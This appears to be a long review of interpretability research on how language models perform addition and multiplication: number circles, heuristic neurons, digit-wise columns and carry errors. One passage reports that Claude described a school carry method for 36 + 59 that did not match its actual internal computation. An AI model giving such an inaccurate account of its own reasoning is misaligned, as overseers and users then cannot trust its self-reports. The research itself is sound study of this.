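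At the answer position, swapping the month or the interval succeeded over 95% of the time just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after the MLP, the success rate for the month was about 80 percentage points lower, while swapping the answer almost always worked. Plain addition showed the same pattern in the same layer.

They then copied activations between the two kinds of problem. Activations from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer February to unrelated month questions, and this worked about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly. In the other direction, activations from "six months after August" made it answer 14 to unrelated sums. This worked more than 60% of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114, as successes. The activations also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September. Errors of exactly 100 are expected from circles with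 periods up to 100, because 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle.

Feucht and colleagues next trained probes to read waves of each period from the model's activations on ordinary sums. They could reliably recover periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and found no special role for a period of 12 for months or 7 for days. They then used the probes' directions to change the sum inside month questions. For "four months after March", changing 7 to 6 should turn July into June, and across the tasks such changes generally produced the expected answer. But they had to make the circles ten times their normal size, which they take to mean that the circles alone may not fully override later computation. Goodfire, where several of them work, calls its own account "compelling, but incomplete".

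Much of the calculation in layer 18 depends on 28 neurons, or 0.2% of its MLP. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, whereas setting all the layer's other neurons to zero cut it only to 86%. The neurons fall into groups, one for each period, and each group's combined output points towards the right position on its circle. Two of the neurons handle whether the sum is odd or even. Without them, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers that were odd when the sum was even, or even when it was odd. Bolton and colleagues found that 92.7% of the wrong tens digits Qwen3.5-2B gave in multiplication were still correctly odd or even. Separate storage of this kind could also help explain that result, though small Llama and Gemma models showed no such tendency.

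### A code that many models share

The same periods appear in models from different companies. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. All eight had the same 63 strongest frequencies, while the strongest frequencies in embeddings of other word pieces matched much less. Štefánik and colleagues chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement, so the comparison with other word pieces matters more than the perfect agreement itself.

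They also built a probe that represents each number as a combination of sine waves, and trained it on numbers in ordinary text, such as recipes and medical records. In most layers of the six models tested, the probe was over 90% accurate at identifying numbers it had not seen in training. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on one layer usually worked on the others, except for the first and last, so the model seems to represent numbers in much the same way across its middle layers.

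*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that OLMo 2 32B did not follow this wave pattern. The paper also linked some arithmetic errors to embeddings that fitted the waves poorly, and adjusting those embeddings to fit better improved accuracy.

Štefánik and colleagues similarly found that the probe could read the correct result from Llama 3.2 3B's activations much more often when the model then answered correctly. This does not show that poorly formed waves cause errors, since a model about to answer wrongly might hold a well-formed code for the wrong number.

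They also tried to correct models that were about to answer wrongly by blending their activations with a vector that the probe decoded as the correct answer. In the best settings, this fixed up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. Later layers can evidently use the code, but the researchers had to supply the right answer. In another test, they did not supply it but skipped layers in which the probe's decoded value moved away from the correct answer. Accuracy on multiplication and division improved in four of six cases.

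### What the circles leave unexplained about products

Kantamneni and Tegmark's only test of multiplication was a × 1.5, for even values of a up to 98. On this test, the helix did worse than the principal components and only slightly better than the polynomial. It recovered about 66% of the effect of the model's own vector, down from 86% for addition. They conclude that the helix may miss some structure in the model's number vectors that matters for other tasks.

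This test examined only how the model stores the operand, so even a perfect fit would not have shown how it forms the product. The multiplier was also always 1.5, whereas a network answering 7 × 14 has to combine two numbers that can both vary.

Models seem to represent products in the same kind of code as sums. Štefánik and colleagues trained their probe on prompts such as "The result of 7 × 14 is" and could read the correct product from some layers with over 80% accuracy. Circles can therefore represent the product, 98, as well as the sum, 21, even though adding the angles for 7 and 14 gives only the sum.

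The same code can also serve multiplication. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, studied a small two-layer transformer trained specifically to multiply, which reached 100% accuracy on four-digit numbers. They trained it on examples with written working, which they gradually removed. Its final activations placed the ten digits at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. That shape comes from waves with periods 2 and 5.

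However, the network calculated using something closer to long multiplication. Heads in its first layer each attended to a pair of digits, one from each operand, and stored information about their product at earlier token positions. Heads in the second layer collected the products needed for each digit of the answer. The model is tiny and reads and writes its digits in reverse order, so a language model may multiply differently. But it shows that finding digits on circles is not enough to identify the calculation that produced them.

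### Whether the model really rotates anything

The same doubt applies to addition, because wave patterns in number embeddings can have a simple statistical cause. *Convergent Evolution* found them in nearly every system it examined, including the raw frequencies with which numbers occur in text. It also compared several networks trained on the same text. A probe could read a number's last digit from the embeddings of a transformer with 300 million parameters, with a chance-corrected score of 85 out of 100. An LSTM, an older type of network, developed an even stronger period-10 pattern, but the probe did no better than chance on its embeddings.

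Suppose the embeddings are sorted into ten groups by last digit. The strength of the period-10 wave and its shorter harmonics depends on how far apart the groups' averages are, not on how widely the embeddings are scattered within each group. If the scatter is large enough, the groups overlap and the last digit becomes unreadable. *Convergent Evolution* proves that, however strong the pattern is, a linear probe may do barely better than guessing.

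This undermines arguments based only on shared frequencies, such as the 63 that Štefánik and colleagues found. It is much less of a problem for results from probes, filters or patching, which test whether information is readable or whether the model uses it.

Patching can show that a model uses a circular code for 21, but not how the model arrived at 21. A network that had memorised every small sum could use the same code for its answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not isolate the step that turns the helices for a and b into the one for a + b. They suspect that the MLPs use trigonometric identities, but did not find that computation in the network. The evidence was also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of their three models, and they think that model probably uses a modified method.

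In the month experiments, the model arranges the months in a circle but does not seem to use that circle for the calculation. Feucht and colleagues found the circle at the position of the month's name. At the answer position, they could not reliably read a circle for the resulting month until layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18 had combined the inputs. Someone who looked only at the month tokens might have concluded that the model adds by moving around a 12-month circle.

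Their neuron results come closest to showing the missing step. Llama's MLP neurons multiply two readings of the residual stream, and the angle-addition formulas also require multiplication. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading responded to the starting month, day or hour and the other to the interval, as expected if the network were multiplying a coordinate of each. On ordinary sums, though, both readings in all 28 neurons responded to a mixture of the two numbers.

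The behaviour of single neurons also has another possible explanation. In one period-5 neuron, the first factor is active when the starting value is a multiple of 5, and the second when the interval is one more than a multiple of 5. This pattern could be one part of a rotation or a small rule for one kind of sum.

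## The view that models combine many small rules

If neurons like that one are small rules, a model could add without rotating anything. Each rule would favour some answers, such as all numbers ending in 1 or all numbers between 10 and 30, and the model would output the correct answer because more rules favour it than any other number. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) calls this a "bag of heuristics" and places it between a general procedure that works for every pair of numbers and a memorised list of answers. This account also covers subtraction, multiplication and division, which the circles have done little to explain.

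### Finding the neurons

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and concentrated on Llama 3 8B. Each prompt had four tokens, such as "226 − 68 =", with no solved examples before it. For each operator, they took 100 prompts that the model answered correctly. They then patched in activations from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", one attention head or MLP block at a time, and scored the effect as

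E = ½ [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

where r is the original answer (158), r′ is the other prompt's answer (38), and P and P\* are the probabilities before and after patching. The score is high if the patch makes 38 more likely or 158 less likely.

To check whether the high-scoring components were enough to do the calculation, they replaced all the others with their average activations over many arithmetic prompts. They measured the result by its faithfulness,

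F = (N(circuit) − N(none)) / (N(model) − N(none))

where N is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token, "circuit" means that only the chosen components are intact, and "none" means that every component is replaced by its average. A score of 1 matches the full model. The table gives the results when they kept all the MLP blocks and only a few attention heads.

| Operator | Accuracy of Llama 3 8B | Attention heads kept | Faithfulness |
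|---|---|---|---|
| + | 97% | 6 | 0.97 |
| − | 96% | 6 | 0.98 |
| × | 84% | 20 | 0.90 |
| ÷ | 92% | 6 | 0.96 |

Multiplication needed more than three times as many heads as the other operations and still had the lowest faithfulness score, 0.90. The score is based on logits, so it does not mean that the reduced network got 90% of the products right.

Nikankin and colleagues next looked for where the answer appears. A probe could read it reliably only at the answer position, from layer 16 onwards, so they patched the MLP neurons there one at a time. Keeping the 200 most important neurons in each of these layers, about 1.5% of the total, was enough for high faithfulness. This came to 3,200 neurons for each operator.

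The lists for different operators overlap. For an average pair of operators, 54% of the neurons on at least one of the two lists were on both. Since the lists are equally long, about 70% of the neurons that matter for one operator also matter for the other.

### What the rules look like

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation for pairs of operands up to 300 to see which inputs activate it. They then applied the logit lens to the vector the neuron adds to see which answers it promotes. One neuron in layer 24, for example, is highly active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its vector raises the logits of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it slightly raises the logits of both 158 and nearby numbers, so other neurons are needed to distinguish 158 from the rest.

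They sorted the rules into five types.

| Type of rule | The neuron fires when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | Subtractions with results from 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | Products that are multiples of 13 |
| Digit pattern | An operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | Sums with a 5 in the tens place |
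| Identical operands | The two operands are equal | Subtractions with the result 0 |
| Several results | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers | Divisions with the result 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

The ten numbers that the "multiple of 13" neuron favours most are all multiples of 13, from 364 to 975. The neuron also fits the rule that one of the operands is a multiple of 13. This makes sense because the product must then be a multiple of 13 too, although a sum would be one only if the other operand were as well.

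Other neurons respond to a single operand. The vectors they add often do not favour plausible answers, and Nikankin and colleagues think later layers use these vectors as inputs. The first MLP block does similar preparation, with some neurons responding to individual number tokens, such as those above 100 or ending in 8.

The researchers labelled the neurons automatically by comparing each one with each rule. If a rule fitted k prompts, they took the k prompts on which the neuron was most active, or on which it contributed most to the correct answer, and counted how many fitted the rule. If at least 60% did, they labelled the neuron with that rule. 91% of the important neurons received at least one label.

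That percentage depends on a generous definition of a match. A neuron can match a rule even if up to 40% of the prompts that activate it most strongly don't fit the rule, and one neuron can have several labels. Nikankin and colleagues also chose the types of rule after looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that people may impose their own categories on a network. The labels become more convincing if they predict the effect of removing the neurons.

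### Removing the rules

In their first test, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons with a given label to zero. They then compared accuracy on 100 prompts that fitted the rule and 100 that did not, all of which the model had answered correctly before. Accuracy usually fell further on the prompts that fitted. The average fall was 29 percentage points, from 95%.

The model still answered most of the affected prompts correctly, partly because several other rules support each answer and partly because many neurons follow their rules unreliably. For example, a neuron that responds to even first operands may fire for most of them but not for 226.

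The second test removed different neurons for each prompt. The researchers worked out which rules should apply to a calculation and deleted the neurons that best matched those rules. This reduced accuracy much more than deleting the same number of neurons whose labels did not apply. The labels therefore predict which neurons a calculation needs, which is stronger evidence for this view than the fact that most neurons can be labelled.

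Deleting 25 matching neurons per layer also brought Pythia-6.9B's accuracy close to zero throughout training, from the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic (23,000 steps) to the last (143,000 steps). Neurons that kept their labels until the end of training provided, on average, 79% of the rules' contribution at the earlier checkpoints. The rules seem to build up gradually, without replacing an earlier method.

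To find out why the rules sometimes fail, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones. The problems with wrong answers had more matching neurons, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. The model seems to have enough rules for these problems, but some of them seem to fire too weakly or support the wrong numbers. Both the difference and the sample were small.

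### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparable mixture of rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model developed by Anthropic. Single neurons in such a model often respond to several unrelated things, so the Anthropic researchers trained a substitute for its MLP blocks with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features have a meaning that a person can name.

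For each prompt, the researchers keep the original attention patterns fixed and add correction terms wherever the substitute differs from the real model. They then calculate how strongly each active feature influences later features and the output. They remove the weak connections, group similar features by hand and draw the rest as an attribution graph.

The graph for "36 + 59 =" has two main paths. On the first, features for adding a number near 57 lead to a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. On the second, features for a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5.

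Lindsey and colleagues call the middle steps "lookup table features" because they connect a property of the inputs directly to a property of the sum. The "6 plus 9" feature works like one entry in a memorised addition table for single digits.

Together, the two results identify the answer, because 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The estimate only has to be accurate to within about 5, but if it were 89, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85. A model that adds this way should therefore sometimes be wrong by exactly 10, as GPT-J often was. For 7 + 14, the model would look up 7 and 4 to get a last digit of 1, and would estimate the sum as near 20.

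An attribution graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about the original model. They test it by changing features in the original and checking whether the output changes as expected. They found their graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases for publication.

### The same features outside sums

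They ran one such test on text with no plus sign. The "6 plus 9" feature was also active in academic references, including one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so each volume's year is 1959 plus its number, and volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

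The feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements. Each observation lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the latest had started at minute 6, so the next number was likely to be 45. In such cases the model must first determine that it needs to add, and which numbers. Lindsey and colleagues do not know how it does this.

The researchers also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in school. The graph does contain the lookup for 6 and 9, but it shows a rough estimate of the whole sum instead of a carried 1. The researchers made a second graph for the conversation in which Claude gave this explanation, and found the same features behind the answer 95.

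Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests that the mismatch arises because Claude learns to explain arithmetic from explanations people have written, but learns to do arithmetic from training to predict the next token. Claude's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence about what the network computes.

### Looking for the rules in single neurons

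The substitute's features are also learned in training, so they could make a model look more orderly than it is. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, avoided this problem by tracing the original neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each sum, they estimated every neuron's contribution from its activation and the output's sensitivity to that activation, treating the network's nonlinear steps as fixed.

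They then tested how well each neuron's contribution distinguished sums ending in a particular digit from all other sums. They scored each neuron by the probability that its contribution is higher for a randomly chosen sum with that last digit than for a randomly chosen sum without it. A neuron that carries no information about the digit scores 0.5, and a score near 0 is as informative as a score near 1. For each of the ten digits, at least one neuron scored 0.9 or more, or 0.1 or less. The best neuron for sums ending in 1, such as 7 + 14, scored 0.999.

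The neurons for the tens digit were less clear-cut. The best one for sums with a 2 in the tens place, such as 21, scored 0.864. Arora and colleagues suspect that these neurons may respond to the approximate size of the sum, which fits the two paths in Claude, one exact and one approximate. But the study looked only for neurons that track properties of the sum, not for the lookup step that combines 6 with 9.

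Arora and colleagues also searched for neurons that track the remainder of the sum after division by each number from 2 to 9. They found one that distinguishes odd from even sums and one for multiples of 5. For 3, 7 and 9, which share no factor with 10, the scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.6, close to chance, so this model seems to have no neuron for sums that are multiples of 7.

Some of these neurons probably have uses outside arithmetic. Neuron 10,436 in layer 28 responds to sums ending in 7, but an automatic labelling system described it as responding to years such as 2017 and 1797.

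### Steering a sum towards another digit

In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) went beyond deleting neurons and tried to produce a particular wrong answer. For example, they tried to make Llama 3 8B answer 120 + 16 with 137 instead of 136.

They first used patching to select 320 neurons in layers 16 to 31. Zeroing these neurons reduced the model's accuracy on sums from 92.0% to 0.3%, while zeroing 320 random neurons made no difference. They then trained a linear classifier to predict each digit of the sum from the selected neurons' activations, and used its weights to rank the neurons by importance for each digit.

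To change a final 6 into a 7, they set the 50 most important neurons for 6 to zero and the 50 most important for 7 to their average activations on sums ending in 7. Across all pairs of digits, this succeeded 81.4% of the time for the last digit and 68.1% for the tens digit. For the hundreds digit, they used 100 neurons and succeeded 39.0% of the time.

The method was less effective in other models. Success rates for the last digit averaged 49.4% in Llama 3.2 3B and 42.3% in Llama 3 70B. For subtraction in Llama 3 8B, the rate was 61.4% with 150 neurons. The researchers also used steering to correct 213 of 388 sums in which Llama 3 8B had got the last digit wrong, but they had to know the right digit to do so.

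Du and colleagues also tried the labelling method of Nikankin and colleagues, which labelled only 66 of their 320 neurons (about 20%). The earlier 91% is not a fair comparison, because Du and colleagues used only rules about single digits of the result. Neurons that follow an operand or a range therefore had no suitable label. The classifier could still read the digits with over 90% accuracy, so neurons that fit no simple rule may carry useful information.

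Two of the neurons that Du and colleagues highlight also appear in the results of Arora and colleagues, who used a different method and a later version of the model. Both studies link neuron 10,436 in layer 28 to sums ending in 7, and neuron 10,778 in layer 30 to sums ending in 6. This agreement makes it unlikely that these roles are an artifact of either method.

### 7 × 14 as a vote

To illustrate how such rules could produce an answer, suppose four rules apply to 7 × 14 and each adds 1 to the logit of every number that fits it. No one has identified these particular rules in a model.

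| Invented rule | 98 (7 × 14) | 21 (7 + 14) | 91 (7 × 13) | 28 (7 × 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple of 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Even | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Between 90 and 110 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The product, 98, matches all four rules, while the sum, 21, matches only the rule for multiples of 7. Those three extra matches make 98 about 20 times as likely as 21. The next most likely answer is 28, which would tie with 98 without the size rule.

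98 fits all of these rules, so 21 can never get more votes than 98, however many of the rules fail. The model would answer 21 only if something else favoured it, such as rules for addition.

The "multiple of 7" rule is plausible for products, given the neuron for multiples of 13. Nikankin and colleagues tested 7 as a divisor but left out some others, such as 12 and 14, because no neurons matched them. For sums, the results of Arora and colleagues count against the rule.

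### Rules and rotations in the same neurons

Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features, the positions on circles that the rotation account relies on, but call them "only a partial view" of the mechanism. A single neuron can fit both descriptions. Suppose a neuron reads the period-10 circle in the direction of 1. For a sum s, its input is

cos(2π(s − 1)/10)

which is 1 if s ends in 1, about 0.81 if it ends in 0 or 2, and about 0.31 if it ends in 3 or 9. If the neuron subtracts 0.9 and sets negative results to zero, it fires only for sums ending in 1. Someone who plots its activations will see a rule, while someone who studies its input will see a circle.

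The steering results suggest that something like this happens in Llama 3 8B. Du and colleagues noticed that steering often failed between digits that were 4 or 5 apart, and suggested a connection with the helix. A more direct check is to average their published success rates by the number of steps between the digits on a circle, where 9 and 0 are neighbours and no two digits are more than five steps apart. The results are below.

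| Steps around the circle | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96.4% |
| 2 | 92.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% |
| 4 | 68.1% |
| 5 | 62.5% |

Changing a final 0 to a 9 worked 93.4% of the time, compared with 29.9% for changing it to a 4. If the model used ten unrelated rules, one for each last digit, there would be no reason to expect this gap. The neurons behave more like overlapping detectors arranged around a circle, with 9 next to 0, although the pattern is weaker for some target digits, such as 7.

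The two accounts disagree about how the model combines the operands. A rotation applies the same formula to every pair of numbers, while a lookup table needs a separate entry for each pair of last digits, or 55 entries if the order does not matter. Claude's "6 plus 9" feature looks like such an entry, but the substitute model is biased toward rarely active features, which could split a smooth calculation into separate pieces. Fitting a helix has the opposite bias because it looks for waves from the start. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama do not settle the question either, because on ordinary sums they responded to mixtures of both operands.

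For products, there is more direct evidence for rules than for rotations, but the rules leave much of the calculation unexplained. A neuron that fires when a product ends in 8 can raise the logit of 98 only if it receives information that the product ends in 8, and the rule does not explain where that information comes from. A neuron could compute the size of a sum by adding its inputs from the two operands. Computing the size of a product takes more than adding them, and neither the search for single neurons in Llama 3.1 nor the steering experiments tested multiplication.

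## The view that models compute digit by digit

Many of the rules researchers have found in neurons concern a single digit of the answer, such as a final 6 or a 5 in the tens place. This fits a third account, in which a network has separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. People adding on paper also work digit by digit, but they go from right to left, so they know each carry before they need it. A language model writes the leftmost digit first, or the whole number at once, so it has to account for carries before it writes the columns they come from.

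### Errors in a single digit

The sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, report that models are more likely to answer 633 or 823, with only one digit wrong, than 831 or 834. A model that treated numbers as quantities and made small slips would tend to give the closer answers, 831 or 834.

When Llama 3 8B was tested on 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals up to 1,000, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. On sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected only one digit, often one other than the units digit. GPT-4o made similar errors on sums of more numbers.

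Levy and Geva also asked Llama which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in one digit. It was wrong 6% of the time when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed. If the model compared quantities, it should be wrong more often on pairs like 121 and 122 than on pairs like 121 and 921.

The comparison task is the better evidence, because the circle account also predicts errors of exactly 10 or 100 in sums.

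### Reading and changing digits

Levy and Geva trained probes on the numbers up to 2,000 to find out how models store digits. For each digit of a number, they trained a probe to find a circle in the residual stream on which the digits 0 to 9 sit 36° apart, so 375 has three positions, one for each digit. They repeated this in other bases, where the same number has different digits. The table shows how often the probes got every digit of an unseen number right, averaged over all layers from the third onwards.

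| Base | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 13% |
| 5 | 67% | 72% |
| 9 | 7% | 8% |
| 10 | 91% | 92% |
| 2,000 (the whole number on one circle) | 0% | 0% |

The result for Llama is more surprising, because Llama has a single token for 375 and does not receive its digits separately. Levy and Geva trained their Llama probes only on numerals, but the probes also worked on numbers written as words, with 68.6% accuracy in the best layer for "zero" to "fifty".

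Neighbours on a circle with 2,000 positions are only 0.18° apart, so the 0% in the last row does not mean the whole number is missing. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, a probe that combines many waves identified whole numbers from most models' embeddings almost perfectly.

The successful probes also don't show that each digit has its own circle, because a probe could read the tens digit from a circle that stores the last two digits together. On a circle with period 100, the numbers ending in 70 to 79 lie between 252° and 284.4°. If a probe turns the circle back by 16.2°, all ten lie closer to 252°, the position of 7 on a single-digit circle, than to the position of any other digit.

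Levy and Geva next gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved the number's vector half a turn around one digit's circle, which should add 5 to that digit. Changing the tens digit, for example, should turn 375 into 325. The model gave the exact intended answer 15% of the time for the hundreds, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units, and it came close about half the time. A similar change along a straight line, as if the model stored numbers by size, succeeded less than 1% of the time.

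The digit positions clearly affect the answer, but the success rate was only 10% to 15%. Levy and Geva suggest this may be because the model stores the number in more than one way, or because it had already copied some of the information elsewhere before layer 3, where they made the change.

### Separate neurons for each column

A model could store digits separately and still calculate with whole numbers. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues therefore looked for neurons that calculate a single column. They studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B, all of which produce a three-digit answer as one token. Each prompt contained one solved example and a new problem, such as "157 + 431 = 588; 347 + 231 =". At first, none of the problems involved a carry.

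For each column, they grouped 1,000 sums by the pair of digits to be added. For example, 347 + 231 and 217 + 651 belong together in the units column, because both require 7 + 1. They then gave each neuron a Fisher score,

F = Σ n_c(μ_c − μ)² / Σ n_c σ_c²

where n_c is the number of sums with digit pair c, μ_c and σ_c² are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation on those sums, and μ is its mean over all sums. The score is high if the activation depends on the digits in that column and on little else. Neurons above a chosen threshold formed the group for that column.

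To test the groups, Baeumel and colleagues copied each group's activations from one problem into another. For example, 347 + 231 is 578, and 261 + 512 is 773. If the units group controls only the units digit, copying its activations from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 578 to 573. The table shows how often such a swap produced exactly the expected answer.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
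|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These figures are for the threshold that worked best for each group, which makes the results look somewhat better than they are. The groups were also large, and the three together contained about 60% of the neurons in the relevant layers of Llama 3 8B.

Swapping the units group in Llama 3 8B lowered the probability of the original answer by 79 percentage points and raised that of the expected answer by 31. Answers with some other mixture of digits from the two problems gained 18 points, so the remaining 30 must have gone to answers that were not such mixtures. Each group therefore mainly affects its own digit, but swapping one also disrupts the rest of the calculation.

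Baeumel and colleagues then tested carries. They copied the units group from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 = 12, into 347 + 231. If the group also handled the carry, the answer should change from 578 to 582. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so the units group supplies the 2 but mostly not the carried 1, which must come from some other part of the network.

The groups also contain neurons that follow simple rules. In Llama 3 8B, a neuron in the units group fires for even sums, and one in the hundreds group fires for sums from 900 to 999. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that each such rule may be part of the calculation for a single column, although they examined only the highest-scoring neurons, by eye. This would reconcile the digit account with the bag of heuristics, because a rule about the range 900 to 999 is also a rule about the hundreds digit.

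### Looking one column ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models with one token per digit check only the next column to the right for a carry. Just before Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B wrote the hundreds digit of a sum, probes could decode the tens digit much more accurately than the units digit. Accuracy for the units digit stayed below 24% in every layer.

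Checking one column is usually enough to tell whether there is a carry into the next. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so 1 is carried into the hundreds. In 147 + 255, they add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units. A model that ignores the units cannot determine whether the first digit of the answer is 3 or 4.

The two models had trouble in exactly these cases. They usually got the first digit right when the tens digits added up to less or more than 9, but were much less reliable when they added up to 9, whether or not the units produced a carry. The close carry errors that Bie and colleagues found in larger models on long sums occur in the same kind of column.

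Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann calculate that a model following this rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. Without a solved example in the prompt, Gemma scored 97.1% and Mistral 94.6%. But the 97.4% figure assumes that all 19 possible column totals, from 0 to 18, are equally likely. With random digits, 10 of the 100 pairs add up to 9, so a model that guesses in those cases would be right about 95% of the time. Mistral's score is close to that, but Gemma's is higher than the rule allows, so Gemma may be using some information from the units.

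The rule becomes less reliable when more numbers are added together. With four numbers, the carry can be as large as 3, and 9 of the 37 possible column totals leave it uncertain. All three models in the study, including Llama 3 8B, became much less accurate on longer sums.

### A carry that the network rounds down

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation for the same errors. They propose a noisy quantisation model, in which the network estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down to a whole number.

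Suppose the columns to the right of the current digit have totals r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, before any carrying. The carry potential is

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

and the correct carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, the tens total is 9 and the units total is 12, so Φ = 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02 and the carry is 1. According to Wen and colleagues, the network's estimate also contains some noise ε, so it uses

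ĉ = ⌊Φ + ε⌋

where ε follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the brackets mean rounding down. If δ is the fractional part of Φ, the probability of an error is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term covers carries that are 1 too low, and the second covers those that are 1 too high.

With σ = 0.05, a potential of 1.02 is only 0.4 standard deviations above 1, and the chance of error is about 34%. At 1.5, the nearest whole number is ten standard deviations away, and errors should almost never happen. A graph of the error rate against Φ therefore has high sides and a flat bottom between consecutive whole numbers, a shape that Wen and colleagues compare to a bathtub.

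They tested this on Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit per token, with 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers. The error rate did rise sharply near whole numbers, and the best fit had noise of σ ≈ 0.05 and an R² of 0.80. At the fifth digit of the answer, 93% of the errors were off by exactly one. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B showed the same pattern, with R² of about 0.7. For Qwen3-4B, the fitted noise rose to 0.12 with four numbers and 0.25 with five. The first and last digits of the answers did not fit the pattern.

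The lookahead rule and the noise model predict different error rates on some sums. In both 251 + 142 and 256 + 142, the tens digits add up to 9, so a model that ignored the units would get the first digit wrong half the time. The carry potentials are 0.93 and 0.98, so with σ = 0.05 the noise model predicts error rates of about 8% and 34%. Comparing many such pairs in the same network would help decide between the two accounts.

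Wen and colleagues also looked for the carry potential inside Qwen3-4B. Among final-layer activations with the same column total, those with higher potentials lay closer to those for the next digit, and wrong answers clustered between the two digits' activations. The researchers then pushed activations along a line from a typical "4 with a carry of 1" to a typical "5 with a carry of 2". In the examples they show, answers near the boundary changed with a smaller push than answers far from it.

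This experiment is weaker evidence than the error rates. The direction points from one output digit to the next as well as from one carry to the next, and the researchers applied it just before the model chooses a token. Shifting the activation towards 5 at that point should raise the logit of 5 however the model computed the carry.

### Correcting the rounding

If the column total is correct and only the carry is unreliable, a check should be able to catch some errors before the model writes them. Wen and colleagues trained one probe to read the last digit of the column total from the final layer, and another to estimate the carry potential. Their method checks whether the two estimates agree with the digit the model is about to write.

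Suppose the first probe gives 4 and the second gives 1.6. The carry should be 1 and the digit 5, so if the model is about to write 6, the method replaces it with 5. If the second probe gives 1.95, the correct carry could easily be 2. With a tolerance of 0.1, the method allows for any potential from 1.85 to 2.05, so it accepts either 5 or 6.

| Method, on Qwen3-4B | Correct digits | Correct whole answers |
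|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.3% | 28.1% |
| Correction with no tolerance | 87.3% | 23.2% |
| Correction with a tolerance of 0.1 | 89.6% | 32.4% |

Without the tolerance, the method fixed 44% of the wrong digits but made about 6% of the correct ones wrong, so fewer whole answers were right than before. With the tolerance, it fixed 30% of the wrong digits and made about 2% of the correct ones wrong.

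In a further test with no tolerance, Wen and colleagues replaced one probe's output at a time with the true value. With the true carry, 96.0% of the digits were correct, compared with 90.5% with the true column total. The carry therefore seems less reliable than the column total, at least as far as these probes can read it.

The gains do not depend on this theory. Replacing each digit with the output of a probe trained to predict the correct digit raised Qwen3-4B's digit accuracy to 89.1%, almost as high as with the more elaborate method. In Qwen3-8B, the simple replacement did better, getting 64.4% of whole answers correct, compared with 57.1% for the correction with a tolerance of 0.1 and 56.3% for no correction.

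### Why products do not fit

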